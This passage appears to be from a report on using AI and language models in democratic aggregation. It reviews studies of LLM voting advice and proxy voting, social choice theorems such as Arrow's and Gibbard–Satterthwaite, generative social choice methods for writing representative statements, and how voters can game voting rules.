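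Atkinson and Saproza could only guess at the cause. Gemini's training data may have contained more about the AfD than about smaller parties, or Gemini may have placed the mainstream conservatives closer to the centre than the experts did. Critics can't examine and dispute Gemini's reasoning as they can the Wahl-O-Mat's formula. The study also tested only one model, and real users would describe their views in conversation, not on numerical scales, so the advice they receive might be biased differently.

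### Longer ballots and absent voters

Choosing between two candidates is about the easiest vote to predict. To test harder ones, Majumdar and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, using data from three US presidential contests and Aarau's participatory budget. The six LLMs, all from older generations and including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3, matched 84.5% of individual choices in the presidential elections. In Aarau, where voters could choose among many projects, they matched 28% in a survey held before the vote and less than 6% in the vote itself. Random guessing gets half of two-candidate choices right, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the models clearly did badly on the longer ballots.

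Most of the models were also only 71% to 76% consistent from one ballot format to another, compared with about 97% for the real voters. A city that used such models as proxies could therefore change people's apparent preferences just by redesigning the ballot. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the same personal information predicted both individual choices and overall results slightly better than the LLMs did.

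The winning projects were easier to predict than the individual ballots, especially under Aarau's method of equal shares. Under this and a related method, the predicted winners matched the real results about 70% of the time on average, well above the rate under the usual rule of funding the most popular projects first. Cheap projects need only a few supporters under equal shares, so they can win even if the predictions are wrong about many other voters. Part of the advantage arose because equal shares selects more projects, but an advantage remained when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

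The same study considered whether AI could stand in for people who don't vote. The researchers used survey answers to identify Aarau voters who had traits typical of non-voters, such as little interest in politics, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. They removed these people's ballots, checked how the winning projects changed, and then replaced the ballots with predictions. In one simulation, they removed 126 of 252 voters for low engagement and used GPT-3.5 to predict the ballots of 94 of them. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than replacing randomly chosen voters did.

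The researchers could check the predictions because everyone in this test had voted. Residents who actually stayed at home may want different things, and a model trained or tested on voters might never reveal this. Majumdar and colleagues do not recommend AI as a substitute for people who choose to abstain, and even a perfect prediction of their views might not carry the authority of a vote.

### Virtual democracy and prediction errors

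Virtual democracy learns a model of each voter, predicts the voters' preferences whenever a decision arises, and combines the predictions with a voting rule. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, developed the idea with a non-profit organisation that distributes donated food, where someone must decide which charity receives each donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who each made about 100 choices between pairs of charities, based on seven features such as the distance from the donor and the date of the last delivery.

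The system, which did not use an LLM, learned to predict such choices with about 90% accuracy and could then rank hundreds of charities for each voter. That is much more accurate than predictions on political questions, but the task was also much narrower. Every decision had the same form and depended on the same few features, while a legislature might vote on matters as different as a clinic and a fishing treaty.

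Since some predictions would still be wrong, Kahng and colleagues wanted a voting rule that would usually give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones. They assumed that errors are random and that the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs of options that it puts in the wrong order. φ is between 0 and 1, and is lower when predictions are more accurate. Under this assumption, the system often reverses two charities that a voter ranks next to each other, but rarely places her last choice above her favourite.

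They proved that one common rule, the Borda count, withstands such errors. With ten charities, it gives each voter's first choice 9 points, her second choice 8, and so on down to 0. If one charity has a large enough lead over another in average points, the probability that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Less accurate predictions require a larger lead. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became rarer as the lead increased.

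They also proved that a rule lacks this protection if it follows head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. Several well-known rules do this, including the Copeland and Schulze methods.

Random errors alone can reproduce the problem of lukewarm supporters. Suppose 100 voters rank ten charities. Of these voters, 60 rank A first and B second, while the other 40 rank B first and A last, so A beats B by 60 to 40. If the system reverses neighbouring charities a quarter of the time, it will wrongly record 15 of A's 60 supporters as preferring B. It will make almost no mistakes about the other 40, because they rank A and B so far apart. B therefore wins by 55 to 45. Adding voters doesn't help, because the proportions of errors stay the same.

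The Borda count avoids the reversal here only because B already wins under the true rankings. A gets 60 × 9 = 540 points and B gets 60 × 8 + 40 × 9 = 840, and the errors barely reduce B's lead. This will reassure someone who thinks B deserves to win because nobody ranks it low, but someone who thinks a 60-to-40 majority should prevail will object that the rule consistently gives the wrong answer.

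The proof that the Borda count is robust to errors also assumes that the errors are random for each voter. The twins that overstated people's willingness to pay for health care, and the models that misjudged whole demographic groups, made systematic errors. If a system underrates the same charity in almost everyone's ranking, the Borda count adds up those errors, and more voters make the wrong result more certain.

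## Combining detailed preferences into one collective answer

Even an AI system that knew exactly how every citizen would rank every possible policy would still need an aggregation rule to turn those rankings into a decision. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, shows that this step is difficult.

Three voters might rank three tax proposals: A, a one per cent rise for hospitals; B, a three per cent rise for hospitals and schools; and C, no rise.

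| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voter 2 wants a large rise but thinks a small one would be wasted. Two voters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever proposal wins, most voters would prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785. Better interviews wouldn't help, because the table already contains each voter's full ranking.

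### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a different rule could avoid the problem, and he listed conditions that a good rule should meet. *Arrow's Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) presents them as five conditions. Each rule in the right-hand column fails exactly one of them.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of consistent rankings | Majority voting, used only where cycles can't occur |
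| Social ordering | The result ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result | Always using the same fixed ranking |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no one person whose preferences always prevail | Copying one citizen's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count |

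Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Some political theorists conclude that "the will of the people" is an illusion. Others reply that nobody should expect a rule to meet every condition.

Most of the argument has been about independence, the condition that the collective order of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. Under the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, the three proposals tie with 3 points each. Suppose the voters change their minds about B, so that their rankings become BAC, CAB and BCA. Each voter still ranks A and C in the same order as before, but A now has 2 points and C has 3, so the change in opinion about B has moved C ahead of A. This matters if an LLM can keep drafting new options, since an extra draft could reverse the order of two existing ones.

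In talk slides published by ICMS, a mathematics centre in Edinburgh, the economist Eric Maskin argues that the independence condition is too strong, because the options a voter places between A and C reveal something about how strongly she prefers one to the other. In the example, A fell behind because voter 1 no longer puts B between A and C. Maskin shows that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version of the condition together with some other standard conditions.

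### What intensity adds

The number of options a voter ranks between two others is a crude measure of how strongly she prefers one to the other, and an AI interviewer could collect a much better one. Arrow left intensity out on purpose because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, meaning how much she values an outcome, to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include intensity, and showed that the impossibility remains unless a rule can also compare one person's gain with another's.

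Suppose the hospital voter and a friend each earn 45,000 dollars a year and would each pay 450 dollars for a hospital extension. A neighbour who earns 100,000 would pay 1,000 dollars for a new road instead. The town can afford only one project. The road wins by 1,000 to 900 if the town adds up dollars, but the extension wins by two per cent to one if it adds up shares of income. Even if an AI system got all three amounts exactly right, they would not determine which unit to use, because that depends on how much a rich person's dollar should count. Calculations of distortion depend on the same kind of comparison.

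Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask everyone to grade the options on a shared scale, such as "poor" to "excellent", but this assumes that people mean the same thing by "excellent".

Whether a government needs such comparisons depends on whether it is holding a vote or judging which policy is best for society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rankings are easier to defend as the basis for a voting method than for judging policies. Sen argued that a planner who judges policies this way may need comparable measures of welfare. An AI system that estimates which policy would benefit citizens most therefore has to weigh their gains against each other, while one that only casts their votes can leave this to the voting rule.

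### Majority cycles over a budget

With three fixed options, a cycle requires an unlucky combination of rankings. Cycles are much harder to avoid when voters can change several things at once. Suppose three districts have to divide 100 million euros, and each has one vote and cares only about its own share.

| Current division | Proposed division | Districts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | (0, 75, 25) | 2 and 3 |
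| (0, 75, 25) | (25, 0, 75) | 1 and 3 |
| (25, 0, 75) | (50, 50, 0) | 1 and 2 |

After three votes, the districts are back where they started. Any other division can also be outvoted, because two districts can always take the third one's money and share it, as when (50, 50, 0) beats an equal split.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this is normal. As McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, puts it, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other when several issues are open. The assumptions are weak. People's preferences have to change smoothly as policy changes, and no two people's preferences may coincide locally, that is, among small changes to a policy. McKelvey also found that a series of votes can end at an outcome that everybody considers worse than another available one. The districts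 could get there in three steps:

| Step | Division | Districts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (33, 33, 34) | |
| 1 | (50, 0, 50) | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | (98, 1, 1) | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (30, 30, 30) | 2 and 3 |

Ten million euros have disappeared and every district has less than it started with, although two out of three districts voted for each change. This can happen only if the districts don't look ahead. The theorem shows that such paths exist, but it doesn't show that real governments follow them.

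Elections mostly hide voting cycles by offering voters a few fixed programmes. The legislature of AI proxies that Schneier and Sanders imagine could consider far more options at any time of year, so it would be more prone to cycles than the ballots it replaced.

### Restricting preferences or the agenda

One reply to the theorems, which allow for any set of preferences, is that real preferences are more orderly. Suppose five voters are choosing only a tax rate, and their favourite rates are 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 per cent. If each voter likes a rate less the further it is from her favourite in either direction, her preferences are single-peaked. The middle voter's favourite, 1.5 per cent, then beats any other rate in a majority vote. Against 2 per cent, it wins the votes of the three people who want 1.5 or less. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting doesn't produce cycles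 when preferences are single-peaked.

Condorcet's three voters don't fit this pattern. No way of lining up the options makes all three rankings single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) asks readers to check in an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Each option is some voter's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, that voter ranks it below the options on both sides.

More detailed information can make this reply less convincing. The hospital voter cares about both the tax rate and whether the law reserves the money for hospitals, so her preferences don't fit on a single line. Restricting preferences also doesn't always prevent cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, where a rule can safely exclude preferences for a smaller piece because nobody has them. The three districts have the same selfish preferences, but they still produce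 a cycle.

Another reply is that legislatures restrict what members can propose and when. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) examines voting on one dimension at a time, such as first on the tax rate and then on the hospitals' share of the money, with no package deals allowed. If preferences on each question are single-peaked, each vote has a stable winner. The combination might still lose to some other package, but the rules prevent anyone from proposing it. People whose view on one question depends on the other would again have to vote without knowing both results.

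Agenda rules can stop a cycle without making the result fairer. Suppose the districts vote on two of the divisions in the first table, then vote between the winner and the third. The division introduced last wins, so whoever sets the order effectively chooses the result. An official with perfect records of everyone's preferences could work out the result of each order before the first vote.

Researchers disagree about how far such control extends. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that cycles would usually stay within a small range of policies, and McKelvey's first version of his theorem, in 1976, was a response to him. Feld, Grofman and Miller later defended a more modest version of Tullock's view in *Limits on Agenda Control*. They used the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters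 in half. When the yolk is small, it is much easier to move policy towards the centre than away from it, so plausible agendas probably end near the centre. This is more reassuring for a large electorate whose views are spread fairly evenly across a few issues than for three districts that each want all the money.

### Choosing a slate instead of a winner

Generative social choice, a method developed by Fish and colleagues, produces a slate rather than a single winner. A slate is a short list of statements that together represent the range of views in a group. The statements may contradict one another.

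The method uses an LLM for two tasks. In a prediction query, the model reads what one participant has written and estimates how she would rate a statement. In a generation query, it receives a group's answers and a number *r*, and writes the statement whose *r*-th highest rating in that group is as high as possible. With six people and *r* = 3, this is a statement that three of them rate as highly as possible, whatever the others think. With *r* = 6, it is the statement with the highest possible rating from the least satisfied person. Fish and colleagues first prove what their method guarantees if the model answers every query perfectly, and then measure how well a real model does.

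Their guarantee is balanced justified representation (BJR). Let *n* be the number of participants and *k* the number of statements on the slate, and let *u<sub>i</sub>*(*α*) be participant *i*'s rating of statement *α*. A slate satisfies BJR if there is a way to assign each participant *i* to a statement *ω*(*i*) on the slate, with *n*/*k* people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* meet all three of these conditions:

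- *S* has at least *n*/*k* members.
- *u<sub>i</sub>*(*α*) ≥ *θ* for every member of *S*.
- *u<sub>i</sub>*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for every member of *S*.

If 100 people share five statements, for example, any group of 20 is large enough to deserve one. If all 20 would rate some possible statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that she rates at 5 or higher. This guarantee applies even if nobody has written that possible statement yet, but it requires only one satisfied member per group.

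Justified representation, an older condition, does not limit how many people one statement can represent. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that two very popular opinions might therefore be enough to satisfy it on a slate of seven, with no constraint on the other five places. Under BJR, a large majority must get a large share of the slate.

Fish and colleagues show that if a group can object whenever all its members prefer another statement, without requiring a common rating *θ*, it can be impossible to find a slate that no group objects to. In their counterexample, six people fall into two groups of three with nothing in common, and the rankings within each group form a Condorcet cycle. A slate of three statements leaves at least one group with at most one of its own. Whichever statement that is, two of the group's three members prefer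 the same alternative, and they can object because two people out of six are enough to deserve a statement.

BJR avoids this because everyone in the objecting group has to be below the same rating. That again requires comparing ratings between people, though less strictly than adding up welfare does. A 5 from one participant has to mean the same as a 5 from another, but the step from 1 to 2 doesn't have to be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

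### The algorithm with six participants

A simple procedure produces a slate that satisfies BJR:

1. Find the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Assign it to the *n*/*k* remaining participants who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it makes the best available choice in each round without planning ahead. To see why it works, suppose a group is large enough to deserve a statement, and all its members would rate the same statement at 5 or higher. Until the algorithm sets aside the first member, the whole group is still available, so the algorithm can find a statement that enough people rate at 5 or higher. The statement it chooses must do at least as well, so the first member set aside gets a statement she rates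 at 5 or higher.

Suppose six people each rate four possible statements about the hospital tax on a scale from 0 to 6, and the slate has room for two of them. A real system would search all possible statements, but four are enough to show the steps.

| Participant | A: small rise, for hospitals only | B: larger rise, for hospitals and schools | C: no tax rise | D: move money from other services |
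|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Each statement has to represent three people, so the algorithm compares the third-highest ratings. These are 5 for A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 3 for D. It chooses A and sets aside participants 1, 2 and 3. Among the other three, the third-highest rating is also the lowest. It is 0 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D, so the algorithm chooses D.

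Participants 5 and 6 both give C the highest possible rating, but it isn't on the slate because they are one person short of the three needed. They get D, which they rate at 2 and 3. BJR didn't guarantee them even that, because a slate of A and B would also satisfy it, with participants 1, 2 and 5 assigned to A and the others to B. Participants 5 and 6 would then each have a statement they rate at 1, and no group of three could object.

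Whether the slate includes a statement they support depends on its length. With three statements, each needs only two supporters, and the algorithm chooses A, C and B. Everyone then has a statement she rates 5 or 6. Whoever sets the slate's length therefore also decides how small a minority can be and still count on being represented.

### When the model can't read every answer

A generation query has to include the answers of everyone in the group, so the amount of text an LLM can read at once limits the group's size. Fish and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee BJR if each generation query covers too few people. The threshold is (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*), which is 16 people when 100 participants share five statements.

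Suppose all 100 people like one statement, but for any 16 of them there is also a statement that only those 16 like. A model that sees 16 people at a time can't tell the popular statement from the niche one, because all 16 like both, so it may return a niche statement every time. Five niche statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 get no statement they like, although their group is large enough to deserve one and all of them would have liked the popular statement.

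Somewhat larger queries make BJR possible but impractical. With eight statements, queries that each cover an eighth of the participants are large enough, but the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of participants. For a million participants, that number has more than 4,500 digits.

But these proofs require a special statement for every arbitrary set of people, which is unrealistic. Real opinions have more structure. A statement that appeals to both strong supporters and strong opponents of a tax will usually appeal to some people in between. Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory. It is the size of the largest group in which every possible subset has a statement that its members, and no one else in the group, rate above some threshold. If opinions vary along three dimensions, and people prefer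 statements closer to their own position, the VC dimension is 4.

When the VC dimension is finite, generation queries can use random samples of participants instead of all of them. The sample size has to be roughly proportional to *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)), where *k* is the number of statements, *d* is the VC dimension and *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. This doesn't depend on the number of participants, so the same sample size would be enough for a city or a country. The sample can still be large. With five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a 1% chance of failure, the expression comes to about 6,400, and the proof multiplies that by an unspecified constant. The model still has to predict every participant's ratings, but it can do so one person at a time.

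### A trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy with 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered open questions, summed up their position in three sentences, and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

To check the prediction queries, the researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o estimate it from the participant's other answers. The estimates were off by 0.93 points on average and, when two ratings differed, put them in the right order 87% of the time. This extrapolation is fairly easy, because the model already had the participant's views on the same subject.

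GPT-4o was worse at generation queries. It could write a statement for people who broadly agreed, but had trouble identifying those people. So the researchers used a separate procedure to group participants with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five statements on the final slate supported legal abortion as a woman's own choice. One opposed abortion in most cases, and one accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life and called for better education to prevent unwanted pregnancies. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that produced the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".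 (The figure of 93 out of 100 in the paper's abstract comes from a different trial, on chatbot personalisation, in an earlier version.)

A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements in a single prompt, 78 of the same 100 people rated their assigned statement "excellently" or "exceptionally". The more elaborate method's slate came closer to satisfying BJR. The researchers looked for groups in each slate that would have preferred a statement from the other, as BJR defines it. The largest such group had five members for the elaborate slate and nine for the simple one. A violation would require a group of 20, but the researchers could test only the statements they had, not every possible one.

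The single-prompt slate also had an advantage, as it includes a statement much like the view of a small group that the proportional slate leaves out. About 8 of the original 100 participants most favoured allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterwards. They were too few to be entitled to one of five statements, and the proportional slate has none for them, although its three statements in favour of legal abortion are nearly identical. A legislator who wants to know how many people hold each view would learn more from the proportional slate, but one looking for possible compromises might prefer the single-prompt slate.

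Fish and colleagues don't think their method is ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that participants also vote on statements written by other participants, and that a slate be adopted only if none of those statements reveals a violation of BJR.

### Length limits and imperfect models

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. Each participant in effect controls an equal share of the words, and a group can pool its shares to include a statement. If six participants have 60 words between them, any two control 20, so participants 5 and 6 could include "Do not raise taxes", which uses only four. A small group therefore gets a short statement instead of none, as long as its view fits within its share.

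The new method also allows for mistakes by the model. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by up to *β* points, and people may like a generated statement up to *δ* points less than intended. Suppose also that the model may find a statement with only a fraction *γ* of the best one's support, and may search only statements up to a fraction *μ* of the permitted length. The method then guarantees that there is no group of at least 1/(*γμ*) times the usual size whose members would all rate some other statement at *θ* or higher but all rate their assigned statements more than 2*β* + *δ* points below *θ*.

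If *β* and *δ* are both 1, *γ* is 0.8 and *μ* is 0.9, a group has to be about 1.4 times the usual size and miss out on more than three points before the guarantee protects it, which is weak protection on a scale from 0 to 6. *β* is the largest possible error, so the average error of 0.93 in the abortion trial doesn't show that *β* was about 1. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can improve on 2*β* + *δ* in the worst case, so a stronger guarantee would need a more accurate model. In simulations with random errors, their method did much better than the worst case.

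PROSE, a working version built with GPT-4o, summarised three sets of 80 drug reviews in 160 words each, and 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 164 words. Its slates received average ratings of 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four alternative methods. One alternative, which always produced five statements of any length, scored lower than PROSE even though its slates were two to three times as long as the word limit. PROSE's slates violated the BJR-style guarantee on 5% to 19% of the test statements, compared with 13% to 68% for the alternatives.

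GPT-4o estimated all of these ratings, none of which came from participants, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used to make its choices. On one set of drug reviews, a model that had never seen the reviews scored 3.15, not far below PROSE's 3.39. A guarantee of proportionality also applies only to the views that go into the system. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends proportional representation to viewpoints simulated by AI, and a slate could represent those viewpoints perfectly while misrepresenting the public.

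### Writing a single statement

Other researchers use AI to look for one statement that a whole group can accept. The Habermas Machine, for example, drafts group statements from individual opinions and leaves the final choice to a majoritarian voting rule. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) criticises systems that choose this way. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. The insulting draft can win if a slight majority prefers it.

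They propose giving groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group with 30% of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same 70% or so of the drafts to it. In the example, just over 1% of the participants could block the insult, because they prefer the 99 neutral drafts. To find a statement that no group can block, the system collects many drafts, then repeatedly picks a participant at random and deletes the draft that participant likes least, until one is left.

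The number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it can be large. The formula requires about 10,800 drafts to come within ten percentage points of the full guarantee with a 5% chance of failure. Nobody could read that many, so a model would have to predict which ones people dislike. The veto also depends on what the model tends to write. If it produces many versions of one position, opponents will find that position harder to block.

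Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to build fairness into the process of writing a consensus statement. LLMs write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They represent each participant by a copy of a model that has been given her opinion, and use the probability this copy assigns to each possible next token to measure how well the token suits her. Each possible statement is a path through a tree of tokens, and the system can compare paths by how well they suit each participant.

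One version of the method picks a complete statement by lottery, with probabilities chosen to maximise the product of everyone's expected benefits. If seven people value only one statement and three value only another, the statements get probabilities of 70% and 30%. No group could do better for its members by controlling only its proportional share of the probability. But the lottery is fair only before the draw, because the statement drawn may give one side nothing.

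Another version looks for the statement that is best for the least satisfied participant. It uses beam search, which keeps several promising beginnings and extends them token by token. Blair and Larson tested it on three issues and scored each final statement by how unlikely it was under the model of the least satisfied participant, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for statements from the original Habermas Machine.

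Beam search had an advantage because it was designed to optimise the same measure, and the Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model. The measure also correlated only fairly weakly with the ratings of 42 real people, though the correlation improved when the model read more of what each person had written. Blair and Larson recommend using the results to help a group understand its views, rather than treating them as binding decisions.

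People's preferences still conflict even when the statements representing them are written in a fair way. If the only options are three budget divisions, (50, 50, 0), (0, 75, 25) and (25, 0, 75), the proportional veto blocks none of them. Letting randomly drawn districts delete options would leave one, but which one could depend on the draw.

### From a slate to a decision

A slate leaves even more undecided. After the abortion trial, a legislature would have five statements, each representing about a fifth of the participants, but it could pass only one law. It might follow the three statements that agree with one another, which would be majority rule. It might choose the statement in between, or give special weight to people who regard abortion as taking a life. BJR doesn't determine which choice is right, because it covers which views appear on the slate, not which should prevail. Boehmer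 and colleagues intend their work at most to inform decisions, not to automate them. For the three districts, a perfectly representative slate would contain three statements, each supporting more money for a different district, and someone would still have to decide how to divide the 100 million euros.

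## How an AI-based system could be gamed or steered

Aggregation rules combine whatever preferences people report, true or not. If the results affected real decisions, some people would try to influence them unfairly. A citizen might exaggerate, an organised group might coordinate its members' answers, and an outside attacker might submit text that misleads the software. The company or agency running the system might also bias the results. A defence against one of these may not stop the others.

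### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategic misreporting means stating false preferences to get a better result. Suppose three citizens rank four plans for a hospital under the Borda count, which here gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first choice to last.

| Citizen | Honest rankings | Only citizen 3 misreports | All three misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
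| 2 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | B, C, D, A | B, C, D, A |
| Result | A wins, 8 points to B's 7 | B wins, 7 points to A's 6 | A and C tie with 6 points |

Citizen 3 gets her favourite plan by pretending that A is her last choice. If the others do the same, they may all end up with C, which each of them really ranks third.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. Their theorem applies to any rule that meets four conditions:

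- It always picks a single winner, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- There is no one voter who always gets her way.

Under every such rule, there is at least one combination of preferences in which some voter does better by misreporting hers. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, and in a large electorate one false ballot rarely changes anything.

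Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, also proved a broader result that covers scores, interviews and bargaining. In any nontrivial procedure that doesn't use chance, the best thing for a participant to say sometimes depends on what the others say. Replacing ballots with conversations therefore doesn't remove the incentive to answer strategically.

Slates have the same weakness. When six participants rated statements about the hospital tax, participant 5 rated statement D, which proposed moving money from other services, at 2. In the second round, the algorithm chose D for her and the two other remaining participants. If she had rated D at 0, the algorithm would have chosen C, her favourite, and participant 4's rating of the chosen statement would have been 1 instead of 3. In a real system, where an LLM predicts the ratings, participant 5 would only have to write that she could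 never accept D.

### Exaggeration

With only two options, a citizen can't do better than vote for the one she prefers. But if she can also report how strongly she feels, she has a reason to exaggerate. In the 51-to-49 example, B wins if everyone reports their values honestly. If A's supporters all claim to value A at 1 and B at 0, A wins by 51 to 49, and the result no longer reflects how strongly people feel. This works only if at least 49 of the 51 exaggerate.

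Averages are also easy to exploit. Suppose five voters want tax rises of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 per cent. The average is 1.5, but the voter who wants 2 can raise it to 2 by claiming to want 4.5. If the system uses the middle value instead, her claim changes nothing. Under this rule, nobody can gain by misreporting, provided that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter likes an outcome less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. But the rule works by ignoring how far each voter is from the middle, which is some of the information a richer system would collect.

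*Overstating*, a theoretical study, finds that strategic voters in large elections with several candidates exaggerate whenever they can express intensity. *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that two scoring systems give such voters the same opportunities if their most extreme ballots match. For these voters, a scale from 0 to 100 then works much like a ballot on which they approve or reject each candidate. This equivalence can fail in small electorates, and it assumes that everyone votes strategically. Many people would probably answer an interviewer honestly and so lose influence to those who didn't.

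### Rankings, points and payments

A designer could ask only for rankings, which prevents people from exaggerating on a numerical scale. But rankings discard most of the information about how strongly people hold their preferences, and people can still misreport them, as citizen 3 did.

A fixed budget of points keeps some of that information. Under quadratic voting, or a simpler scheme that gives everyone one bonus vote to use on any question, a citizen who exaggerates on one question has less influence on the others. She still has a reason to save her points for close questions, even if she cares more about one whose result looks certain. She also has to know all the questions before she spends her points.

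Groups can get around the rising price of votes. Suppose ten people each care about a different question. Acting alone, each would pay 100 credits for ten votes on her own question. If all ten instead buy one vote on each of the ten questions, every question still gets ten votes, but each person spends only 10 credits.

Payments can make it in a person's interest to report her preferences honestly. In the town that can afford either a hospital extension or a road, the extension is worth 450 dollars each to the hospital voter and her friend, and the road is worth 1,000 to a neighbour. Suppose the town chooses the project with the higher reported total and charges each person for the loss that her report causes the others. The road wins, and the neighbour pays 900 dollars. If the hospital voter had claimed 600, the extension would have won by 1,050 to 1,000, but she would have paid 550 dollars,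 which is 100 more than it is worth to her. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the scheme assumes that everyone prefers to pay less, which rules out some preferences.

The scheme fails if two people cooperate. If the hospital voter and her friend both claim 1,100, neither claim changes the result on its own, so they get the extension and pay nothing. Payments also give more influence to people with more money, which most supporters of democracy would reject.

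Officials could also remove any incentive to misreport preferences by drawing one citizen's ballot at random and enacting her first choice. But an option that one per cent of citizens rank first would have a one per cent chance of winning, however much everyone else disliked it.

### Computing the best false ballot

A voter can exploit a rule only if she can work out which false ballot would help her. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked whether this calculation could be hard enough to protect elections. For many common rules, it is too easy to do so. A voter who knows the other ballots puts the option she wants to win at the top, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without beating it. If no remaining option can fill the next place, no ballot would make her choice win. Citizen 3 would put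 B first, then C and D, and A last.

Bartholdi and colleagues also found a rule for which these steps don't work. Copeland's method scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its losses. One version, similar to a system used in chess tournaments, breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each option has beaten. Ranking a favourite higher can then accidentally help its rivals, so the voter may have to search a huge number of rankings. With twenty options, there are more than two billion billion. They proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. A later proof gave a similar result for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and passes those votes on to the voters' next choices.

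A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in nearly every case. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh, 2010) describes experiments on many millions of elections, some based on real voting records. In almost every one, a computer could easily find a successful false ballot or prove that there was none. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) conjectures that this is equally easy for a single voter in any single transferable vote election with up to a hundred voters and candidates.

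AI proxies would remove most of what remains of this barrier. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, pointed out that an expert has to write a strategic voting program only once, and then many unsophisticated voters can use copies of it. They proposed a preliminary round that pairs the options and eliminates the less popular one in each pair. This makes even simple voting rules hard to exploit, especially if officials draw the pairs after people have voted. But their proofs also show only that manipulation is hard in the worst case, as the number of options grows.

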